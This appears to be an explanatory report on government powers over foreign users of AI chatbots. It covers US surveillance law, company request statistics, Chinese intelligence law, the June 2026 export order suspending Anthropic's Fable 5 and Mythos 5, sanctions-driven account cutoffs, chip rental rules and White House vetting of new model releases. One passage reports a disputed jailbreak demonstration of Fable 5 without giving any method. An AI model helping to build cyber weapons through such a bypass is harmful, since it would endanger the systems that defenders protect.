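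A target must be a foreigner whom officials reasonably believe to be outside the United States, and the purpose must be to acquire foreign intelligence. No one has to suspect the target of a crime. Foreign intelligence includes information that relates to America's defence or the conduct of its foreign affairs, so an engineer at an Indian shipyard might qualify just because of her work. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the community news site anoni.net, cites government statistics that put the estimated number of targets in 2025 at 349,823. That is roughly one for every 22,000 people outside the United States, though some targets may be organisations.

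Section 702 is no longer in force, but collection under it continues. It was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and Congress passed short extensions, the second on 30 April for 45 days (Michigan Public, 2026). The House then failed to pass another, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the section was automatically repealed on 12 June. But the court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire. Companies must still obey the directives they have received, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse.

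The Brennan Center, an advocacy group that anoni.net cites, calculates that the current approval lasts until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, which relies on reporting by The Intercept, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told Congress in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal because he feared that companies would stop complying. By mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill.

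If Congress does nothing, foreign users will gain some protection, because the government will generally have to go to the court for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The shipyard engineer is neither. However, two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

The debate in Congress is about Americans' privacy. Communications between a foreign target and an American end up in the same databases, and civil liberties groups want the FBI to get a warrant before it searches them for an American's messages. The FBI counted 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022. A warrant rule could reduce that number further, but it would not protect the programmer, whose messages an agency could still collect and read.

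Section 702 almost certainly applies to AI developers, at least for hosted chatbots. It covers "electronic communication service providers", a term that includes the same two kinds of business as the Stored Communications Act. Pervaiz (2026) observes that these definitions govern access to data under both section 702 and the CLOUD Act. So if chatbots are covered for criminal warrants, they are probably covered under section 702 too.

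It was once less clear which companies Section 702 covered. The emptywheel blog's *FISC rules that redacted is not subject to FISA 702* (2023) analysed a ruling in which the surveillance court looked at what each of an unnamed company's services did, and found that the company was a covered provider for some of them but not for another. In 2024 Congress extended the definition to any other service provider with access to equipment that people use to transmit or store communications. It made exceptions for places such as homes and restaurants, but none of them fits a data centre. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the change let the government compel help from "a dizzying range" of companies. An agency might get an AI company's data from the cloud supplier that stores it.

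The FBI can also demand data with a *national security letter*, which a senior FBI official can sign without going to a judge by certifying that the information is relevant to an investigation into terrorism or foreign spying. The FBI can use it to get limited information about who a user is, but not her prompts. It can forbid the company to reveal that it received the letter, and the company can challenge both the letter and the ban in court.

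| Instrument | Who approves it | What officials must show | What they can get | Who can contest it in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor or agency, usually without a judge | Relevance to an investigation | Name, email address, payment details | Mainly the company |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Prompts, answers and files | The company |
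| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Relevance to a terrorism or spying investigation | Limited identity information | The company |
| Section 702 directive | The surveillance court approves the programme; officials pick the targets | A foreigner, believed to be abroad, and a foreign intelligence purpose | Content and records | The company, before the surveillance court |

Companies have occasionally used their right to contest such orders. In 2007 Yahoo refused to obey directives under the law that preceded section 702, mainly arguing that they violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. That law expired while the case was in court, but in 2008 the surveillance court held that the directives were still binding and ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo appealed and lost. Its users could not have joined the case because they did not know about it.

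### What the companies report

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests, and OpenAI's are growing fast.

| OpenAI | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for account details and other non-content data | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Requests for content | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 1 | 10 | 28 |

The figures in the first column are from OpenAI's report for that period, and the latest are from its *Trust & transparency* page. The total rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, from 71 to 794. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over data for 62 of the 75 requests for content, which affected 84 accounts, or about one for every ten million of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI turned down nine of the ten emergency requests, which come without a legal order.

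Anthropic has received far fewer requests. It reported none for January to June 2025. From July to December 2025, it received two requests for content, covering eight accounts, and complied with both. It also received 20 requests for other data and disclosed data in response to seven of them. Another seven requests asked it to preserve data. These were still its latest figures when it updated its transparency page in July 2026.

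None of these reports breaks down requests by the country of the requesting government or of the user. This is a serious gap because OpenAI's American company sometimes answers legal demands from foreign governments directly, so an unknown number of the requests may have come from the Indian or British government. The reports also omit how often a judge barred the company from telling the user and how often the company went to court. OpenAI's summary for 2026 omits the number of disclosures. If an agency gets chats from a cloud supplier, or from a business that built its own product on a model, the developer may have no request to count.

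The public knows least about intelligence requests, because the law lets companies report their number only in broad ranges. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 national security letters and FISA demands combined, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic publishes its range a year late, and for 2024 it was 0 to 99. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether either company has ever received a section 702 directive. But at most 249 OpenAI accounts were affected in those six months, a tiny fraction of the number of section 702 targets.

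### The case for these powers

Defenders say that most demands concern ordinary crime, and this is very likely true of the requests OpenAI received in the second half of 2025. It received 309 requests outside the national security category and at most 249 within it. The Congressional Research Service lists arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism among the cases in which investigators have sought or used chatbot histories. Some of these crimes have victims abroad, and an Indian fraud victim would presumably want the police to be able to read the fraudster's chats. If a company could put its logs out of reach by storing them in another country, criminals would soon start using that company.

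They also point out that a warrant needs a judge's approval. This constrains the agents, because the judge is independent of them and can turn them down. An agency can't get a warrant merely because it is curious about the programmer or dislikes her politics. By the standards of the republican theory, the judge gives her some protection, though she has no say in the procedure and the judge hears only from the government.

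Section 702 is harder to defend in this way, because the court never reviews the choice of an individual target. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* describes the targets as spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators, cartel leaders and hackers. According to NPR, as quoted by anoni.net, the government also says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. Both claims could be true, and the programme could be worth having, even if officials had the legal power to target a harmless engineer. Someone who measures freedom by the probability of interference will be reassured by the small share of people affected. A republican who accepts that reading a person's confidential drafts can be interference will ask who could stop officials from targeting the engineer, and outside the American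 government only the company could try.

### Chinese chatbots

A user in Nairobi who switches from Claude to the chatbot that DeepSeek hosts moves from a developer based in the United States to one based in China. DeepSeek's privacy policy says that it stores users' data in China, where the law gives the state broad powers to obtain it. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that cooperation. A separate law from 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data to protect national security or investigate crimes.

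The American rules list the companies they apply to, what officials must show, and where a company can object. The Chinese intelligence law has no comparable detail. It requires agencies to act lawfully and respect human rights, and it lets people report abuses, but it does not require agencies to go to court before asking for data or give companies a way to challenge a request in court.

Some specialists caution against reading Article 7 too broadly, since "in accordance with the law" could mean that an agency needs further legal authority for each demand. That reading is fair, but it gives a foreign user little protection, because a company that insisted on it would have to rely on Chinese courts, which answer to the Communist Party, to enforce it against the state's security services.

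There is no well-documented public case of a Chinese agency obtaining a foreign user's chatbot history. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because the law requires secrecy and Chinese developers don't publish counts of government data requests as OpenAI does. European regulators have acted on the risk alone. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful, saying the company had not shown that Germans' data would be as well protected in China as in the European Union.

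For intelligence purposes, the two systems treat the programmer more similarly than their reputations suggest. Neither government has to suspect her of anything or tell her that it has obtained her data. The main difference is in what the company can do. Yahoo was able to challenge its order in court, and although it lost, the ruling eventually became public.

### Britain's order to Apple

Governments also seek data from companies based in other countries. Britain's agreement with the United States lets it send orders directly to American providers. Appleton, citing the Justice Department, reports that Britain sent more than 20,000 orders in two years, most of them to intercept communications in real time, though elsewhere in the same report he gives that number as a yearly figure.

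In January 2025, according to press reports, the British government secretly ordered Apple to make its customers' encrypted backups readable. The order concerned an optional feature that encrypts data in Apple's cloud so that Apple has no key, and it reportedly applied to users anywhere in the world. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 allows a minister to give such an order to a foreign company, with a judicial commissioner's approval, and forbids the company to reveal it.

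The Washington Post revealed the order anyway in February. Apple withdrew the feature from British customers, left it in place for everyone else, and challenged the order before a British tribunal. Britain's demand would have affected a Kenyan's backups, but its main threat was to Apple's business in Britain, and Apple could limit the damage by offering British customers less. Apple could not have escaped a valid order from the United States in the same way.

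Apple's home government also took its side, with American officials objecting to a foreign government weakening the security of Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Users in third countries benefited, although the American government was not acting for them. In October the press reported that Britain had issued a new order in September, covering only British users' data.

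## Orders that cut foreign users off

Users notice at once when a government orders a developer to cut them off, whereas they may keep using a model without ever learning that an agency has read their chats. The best-known example of a cutoff began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both for every customer worldwide.

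### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to a group of network defenders and infrastructure providers, because it was unusually capable at cybersecurity. Fable 5, launched days before the letter, was a model of the same class with safeguards meant to make it safe for everyone else.

Anthropic received an *is-informed letter*, a notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking. Bloomberg News saw a copy, and Business Standard carried its report. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States.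 Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, which was almost 3 a.m. on Saturday in Bengaluru. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not cover Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A customer with a billing address in Ohio, for example, might be a Canadian student. Anthropic later pointed out that the order took effect immediately, according to Free Press Journal. The company therefore had no time to start checking passports.

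The programmer in Bengaluru could still use Anthropic's other models, and Fable 5 was so new that she could hardly have come to depend on it. Network defenders who had Mythos 5 lost more, because they were using it to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers did.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the following Monday. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure providers, which DW describes as American cybersecurity firms. Fortune (2026) reported that the new letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June and that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide by the next day.

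In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the two models, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models", according to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The last commitment extends well beyond the fault that supposedly caused the dispute. DW reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Foreign users therefore regained access on terms they had no part in negotiating, and their access now depends partly on whether Anthropic keeps its commitments to the US government.

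### Disputed reasons

The Commerce Department gave no public reason when it imposed the order. The fullest account of the government's side came from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a *jailbreak* of Fable 5, a way of getting the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Sacks claimed that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

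The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. If so, the warning deserves some weight, since Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic had to withdraw its best product, though the warning could have been honest and still mistaken.

Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which someone asked Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. The company distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of attacks, and said that nobody had found one despite thousands of hours of testing. In its statement that evening, Anthropic did not mention an earlier request to withdraw the model.

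Later reporting mostly supports Anthropic on the technical point. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that a security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak". The demonstration is not public, so these accounts do not settle the matter.

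Hoefer argues that the two sides may also have disagreed about what would justify a control. In its defence, Anthropic assumes that a government should restrict a model only if it gives attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Officials might instead restrict any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, reasoning that nobody can take the ability back once it has spread. Under that second standard, foreign users could lose access to almost any leading model next, since nearly all of these models can do something that officials might call sensitive.

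The day after the shutdown, Albergotti (2026) reported a different explanation in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. One unnamed person told him that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. According to Hoefer, Anthropic says that officials never raised the issue. The suspicion would explain why Lutnick used a rule about foreign military intelligence, but it remains unconfirmed, and even if it is true, officials would still have to explain why they cut off Canada and Japan.

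Some also speculated that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. This is suspicious but not conclusive, since the jailbreak report concerned only Anthropic's model.

### Whether using a model is an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department require licences for civilian goods, software and technology that could also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations.

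The bureau fairly often sends "is-informed" letters to American makers of chips and chip-making equipment, telling them they need a licence to supply particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the letter to Anthropic unprecedented in its breadth, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

The provisions Lutnick cited are a poor fit for so broad an order. Section 744.22 of the regulations covers military-intelligence uses by specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it odd that he relied on this section to restrict all foreigners, and notes that he identified no military-intelligence use of the models. He also cited a part of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.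 This fits better but doesn't settle what Anthropic would be exporting if it let the programmer in Bengaluru use Fable 5.

Lawyers largely agree that model weights can count as technology under the regulations, and that sending them abroad would be an export. But when the programmer uses a hosted model, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

A control on weights could still affect foreigners on Anthropic's staff through the *deemed-export* rule. Under this rule, a company that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreigner, even in an American office, counts as having exported it to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer in San Francisco opened Fable's weights, the government could treat Anthropic as having sent them to India. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the fault.

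The model's answers might also count as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some hacking software is a controlled item. If Fable 5 gave a user in Minsk instructions for building such software, its answer might be an export even though the model never left Virginia. Rozenshtein takes this theory seriously. But it covers only dangerous answers, and most users want help with things like invoices. In his letter, Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not say which answers worried him. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

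The remaining question is use of the model itself. The bureau had long treated remote computing as a service, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes its reasoning that a company providing computing capacity does not ship any commodity, software or technology to the user. The programmer receives text from Fable 5 but never sees its weights, design or source code. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release of it, because the technology has not been revealed.

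The government could reply that a user can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In *distillation*, a developer sends another developer's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. So giving foreign users access might slowly transfer the technology.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. With effort, an engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, but the deemed-export rule exempts object code anyway. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a chatbot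 one. This is a strong argument about the regulations, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless or that Congress couldn't pass a law against it.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology, but it has not become law. According to WilmerHale, the bureau had pushed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed more power. This counts against the June order, although agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

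Rozenshtein calls the order's legal basis plausible, while the Harvard Law Review calls treating access as a release "a considerable stretch". However, both think that a control on weights would have a firm legal basis and that a control on ordinary use would not. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

Anthropic complied the same evening, without waiting for a court ruling. It objected to the government's evidence and procedure but called the order a legal directive. Few executives would have defied it, since a wilful violation of the 2018 Act can bring up to twenty years in prison. The US government can therefore command a firm even when its legal authority is doubtful, provided that the penalties for defiance are much worse than the money lost by complying.

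### A kill switch against Europe?

European politicians saw the shutdown as proof that the United States had a "kill switch" for technology their countries depend on. The French MP Philippe Latombe said it proved wrong those who had claimed Washington would never order such a disruption. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", and Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for the French developer Mistral.

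Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, thinks they misread it. If the press reports are right, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for all users, including Americans, and seem to have been content when the company did so. He therefore considers the case a security problem in need of better governance, not an attack on Europe.

Christakis argues that Lutnick's letter singled out foreigners because export law was the only legal tool available. Export law restricts what foreigners may receive, but it gives the government no clear power to stop an American from using an American model at home. In the 1990s, the United States similarly restricted the export of strong encryption while Americans remained free to use it.

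The alternatives he considers all have limits. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president would have had to declare an emergency whose source was substantially abroad, and the Act exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's text. The Defense Production Act mainly lets the government direct production, so it is poorly suited to recalling a product. No American agency can recall an AI model the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against a dangerous drug.

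Christakis criticises the order itself for cutting off a French hospital's security team because of its nationality, when its terms would not have covered an American criminal. He also criticises the secrecy, the failure to warn allies, and the reported ninety-minute ultimatum.

His account of the officials' aims is probably right for the first two weeks, when everyone lost the models. It fits the last few days less well, because the first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were American. Officials may have chosen this small group because they could check it quickly, but defenders abroad still had to wait.

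The legal side effect also matters more than Christakis acknowledges. If he is right about the law, the government can quickly cut off foreigners' access to a model but has no comparable way to cut off Americans. Americans lost the models in June only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users. A company that had checked its users' passports could have obeyed the same letter by cutting off only foreigners, and its American customers would have had little reason to complain. Better identity checks would therefore make such an order easier for the government to use.

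The republican complaint holds even without hostility to Europe, though hostility would make another such order more likely. Commercial interests make one less likely. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that excessive controls drive foreign buyers to other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop their own technology. He says this happened with night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption. Rozenshtein thinks the government wanted a quick settlement in June because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American industry. But this damage builds up over years, and an official worried about an attack next week may give it little weight.

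### Sanctions and the court in The Hague

Export controls restrict where a technology may go. With *sanctions*, a government can instead forbid everyone under its jurisdiction to do business with a named person or organisation. Someone the United States has sanctioned can't avoid the ban by switching from Claude to ChatGPT, because every American company has to obey the same list.

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the International Criminal Court's investigations of Americans and of allies such as Israel. The court, in The Hague, had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Its prosecutor, Karim Khan, a British citizen, was the first official sanctioned. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

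Many Europeans concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court. Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, but it did not deny that Khan had lost his account. It referred to the "disconnection" of a sanctioned official and said it had been in contact with the court throughout. So the sanctions led to Khan losing his email, while the court as a whole kept its service. It is unclear how far Microsoft pressed for this result and how far the court agreed to it.

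Microsoft apparently had some choice. When the United States sanctioned four of the court's judges that June, the company said it did not suspend their accounts. This suggests that a firm can sometimes protect a customer by reading sanctions narrowly, though at its own legal risk. The court did not want to rely on that, and in October it confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

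In August 2025, the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. He told Le Monde that American firms such as Amazon and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia had cancelled his booking at a hotel in France. American companies that sell AI models have the same legal duty to comply with sanctions.

The sanctions extend beyond court officials. In September 2025 the United States sanctioned three Palestinian human rights groups for helping the court investigate Israelis, and The Intercept later reported that YouTube had deleted their channels. The legal-aid office in Nairobi would risk sanctions too if it took on such a case. If sanctioned, it would lose access to every American model at once, along with its email and probably its bank. A lawyer might argue that a chatbot's answers are exempt as informational materials, but a company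 has little reason to risk criminal penalties by testing that argument for a customer in Kenya.

### An Indian refinery and European sanctions

Governments other than the developer's home government can also prompt a cut-off. Nayara Energy, which is 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, runs one of India's largest oil refineries and thousands of filling stations. On 18 July 2025 the European Union put Nayara on its sanctions list. A few days later Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and Teams accounts.

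Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned Nayara. The company sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that no American or Indian law required Microsoft to suspend its services. Microsoft restored them within days, before the court ruled. It said it was discussing continuity of service with the European Union, so the lawsuit may not have been the reason for the restoration.

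The EU had this influence because Microsoft has subsidiaries, staff and data centres in Europe, all of which must obey European law. OpenAI and Anthropic also do business there. Authorities in a large foreign market can therefore sometimes influence what an American company does for a customer in a third country, and that customer may have no more say in EU decisions than in American ones.

Still, an American company that found European sanctions intolerable could in principle close its European subsidiaries and leave the market, but it couldn't escape its home government as easily.

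Nayara also had advantages that the programmer lacks. It supplies a significant share of India's fuel, it could afford a lawsuit, and its own government had publicly objected to the European sanctions. Someone with a personal account would probably have received only an automated email.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Governments can also cut people off from the computing power that models need. For several years, Chinese companies have been unable to legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. Data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours grew rapidly to meet the demand.

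On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule that requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the sender knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The rule took effect three days later. A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country on an American arms-embargo list. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names China and Iran among these countries, as well as Haiti, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

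The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of a chip's computing power. An Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, counts for 15,832 units, so a data centre crosses the limit with 758 of them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). That many chips can serve a great many users, but it is far fewer than the clusters that train frontier models contain.

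The rule still applies after the chips arrive. If a Malaysian operator bought its chips for local customers and later wants to rent a thousand H100s to a Chinese firm, it needs permission from the US government, even though both companies are foreign and the chips never leave Malaysia. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Chip sellers must ask data centres how the centres check their customers. If a data centre won't answer, the bureau presumes the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

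A Chinese company can't easily avoid the rule by working through another company. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a customer uses the rented chips to train or supply models for companies from restricted countries. A data centre serving a Singaporean AI firm with a large Chinese client could therefore need a licence.

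| Who | How the rule affects them |
|---|---|
| A Chinese company renting more than 12 million units outside the United States | The data centre or its chip supplier needs a licence |
| A Chinese company renting chips inside the United States | The rule does not apply, because nobody has exported the chips |
| An Indonesian company buying advanced chips for its own data centre | The seller needs a licence, whoever the customers are |
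| An American company buying the same chips for a data centre in Indonesia | No licence under the country requirement, but the supplier must file monthly reports |
| A Kenyan using Claude or ChatGPT | No direct effect |

The Kenyan might be affected indirectly if she used a Chinese chatbot instead. A Chinese developer that rents chips in Malaysia to answer questions from Africa could lose them, and its service might become slower or more expensive. So someone who switches to a Chinese model to escape American power may still depend on chips that the US government controls.

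The rows on Indonesia reflect a separate part of the rule, which requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau says there is a high risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to prohibited users. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, which gives American cloud providers an advantage in all five countries. An Indonesian firm that wants to run an open-weight model on its own advanced chips must wait for a licence or rent from an American company that could receive orders from Washington. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that the department may add more countries.

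The legal basis is in some ways firmer than it was in June. A chip shipped to Malaysia is plainly an export, and the government has long set conditions on how buyers use American goods. But WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act supports the whole rule, because parts of the rule seem to regulate renting out computing power, a service the bureau had previously sought a new law to cover. National Law Review reports that the bureau now claims some of these rentals were illegal from 2023, which surprised companies that had thought them lawful.

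The rule removes the Biden administration's control on model weights but does not decide whether using a hosted model is an export. The department had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the control but had left it in the regulations until now, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Lutnick did not rely on that control when he wrote to Anthropic, and removing it would not stop the department from sending another company a similar letter.

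## Government say over which customers get new models

A government can also influence who gets a new model first, and it may not need a legal order. OpenAI meant to open its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. American officials asked OpenAI to start with a small group of customers. It agreed, although no law required it to, and the programmer in Bengaluru had to wait until 9 July.

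### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gives several agencies 60 days to design a "voluntary framework" for reviewing *covered frontier models*. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs America's electronic spying, decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities.

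Under the framework, a developer can ask officials whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early to help protect critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

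The 30 days come before the partners get the model, though many accounts describe this as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to its partners for 13 days. If a developer did the same after giving the government the full 30 days, everyone else would wait 43 days.

Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give a federal standards institute access to major new models for testing before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order went further by giving officials a part in choosing the first customers.

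The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or permits. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, calls the export controls imposed on Anthropic ten days later a stark contradiction of that promise. The controls may have contradicted it politically, but they did not do so legally, because the clause says only that the section creates no licensing power, and another clause preserves the agencies' existing powers, including export control. The order also gives nobody rights they can enforce against the government, so a company left off the list of partners could not rely on it in court.

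### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Officials intervened over GPT-5.6 more than a month before the framework was due. On 24 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. An unnamed source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

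Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to what it called "a small group of trusted partners", and said it had told the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source confirmed that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

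The White House denied that it approves releases. In *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears reports that one official said "no such permission is required or granted". The statement is legally correct but misleading about what happened, because OpenAI changed its launch at the government's request and waited for a signal before widening it.

It is less clear whether the government interfered with the programmer. She had never used GPT-5.6, so she had built nothing on it, and she waited only 13 days. But OpenAI had planned to serve her that day, so officials took away an option she was about to get.

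### Lists of approved customers

If a model is never released to the general public, the list of approved customers determines who can use it. Anthropic used to decide for itself who could use Mythos, through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Officials were trying to influence these choices before the executive order. On 30 April the administration told Anthropic that it opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more companies and organisations, according to Bloomberg and Wall Street Journal sources cited by AI Law Wiki.

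On 17 July CNBC reported that officials were taking over the decision about who gets new models. According to Quartz's (2026) summary of the report, a programme called Gold Eagle would create a central government body to decide which partners could join a new model's launch, and companies would need its approval before bringing anyone in. The White House still called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

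CNBC's sources were unnamed, but the public facts fit their account. In late June, the Commerce Department had decided who could have access to Mythos 5, and OpenAI had given the government the names of its partners. It is unclear whether officials approve every name or only object to some.

By September, companies were eager to join the list of trusted partners but didn't know how it worked. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly among the most sought-after in corporate America. DW had noted in the summer that the administration had not revealed how, or on what grounds, it would vet organisations that wanted Mythos.

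### What was public by December

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies on it three days later. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The White House had still not published the framework by 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know. There is no sign that it had done so by early December.

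Some of what the framework covers is known from leaks. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that developers can submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. So if the legal-aid office in Nairobi runs an open-weight model, the framework doesn't restrict it. But the wording Axios reports doesn't rule out asking an American developer to submit a model before publishing its weights. The threshold for a "covered" model was not public.

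The criteria for trusted partners were also unpublished, and there was no public explanation of whether a foreign organisation could apply or which office it should contact. The executive order doesn't exclude foreigners, but its examples of who should get help with access are state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Companies may also become better at separating customers by nationality. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that after the June directive Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

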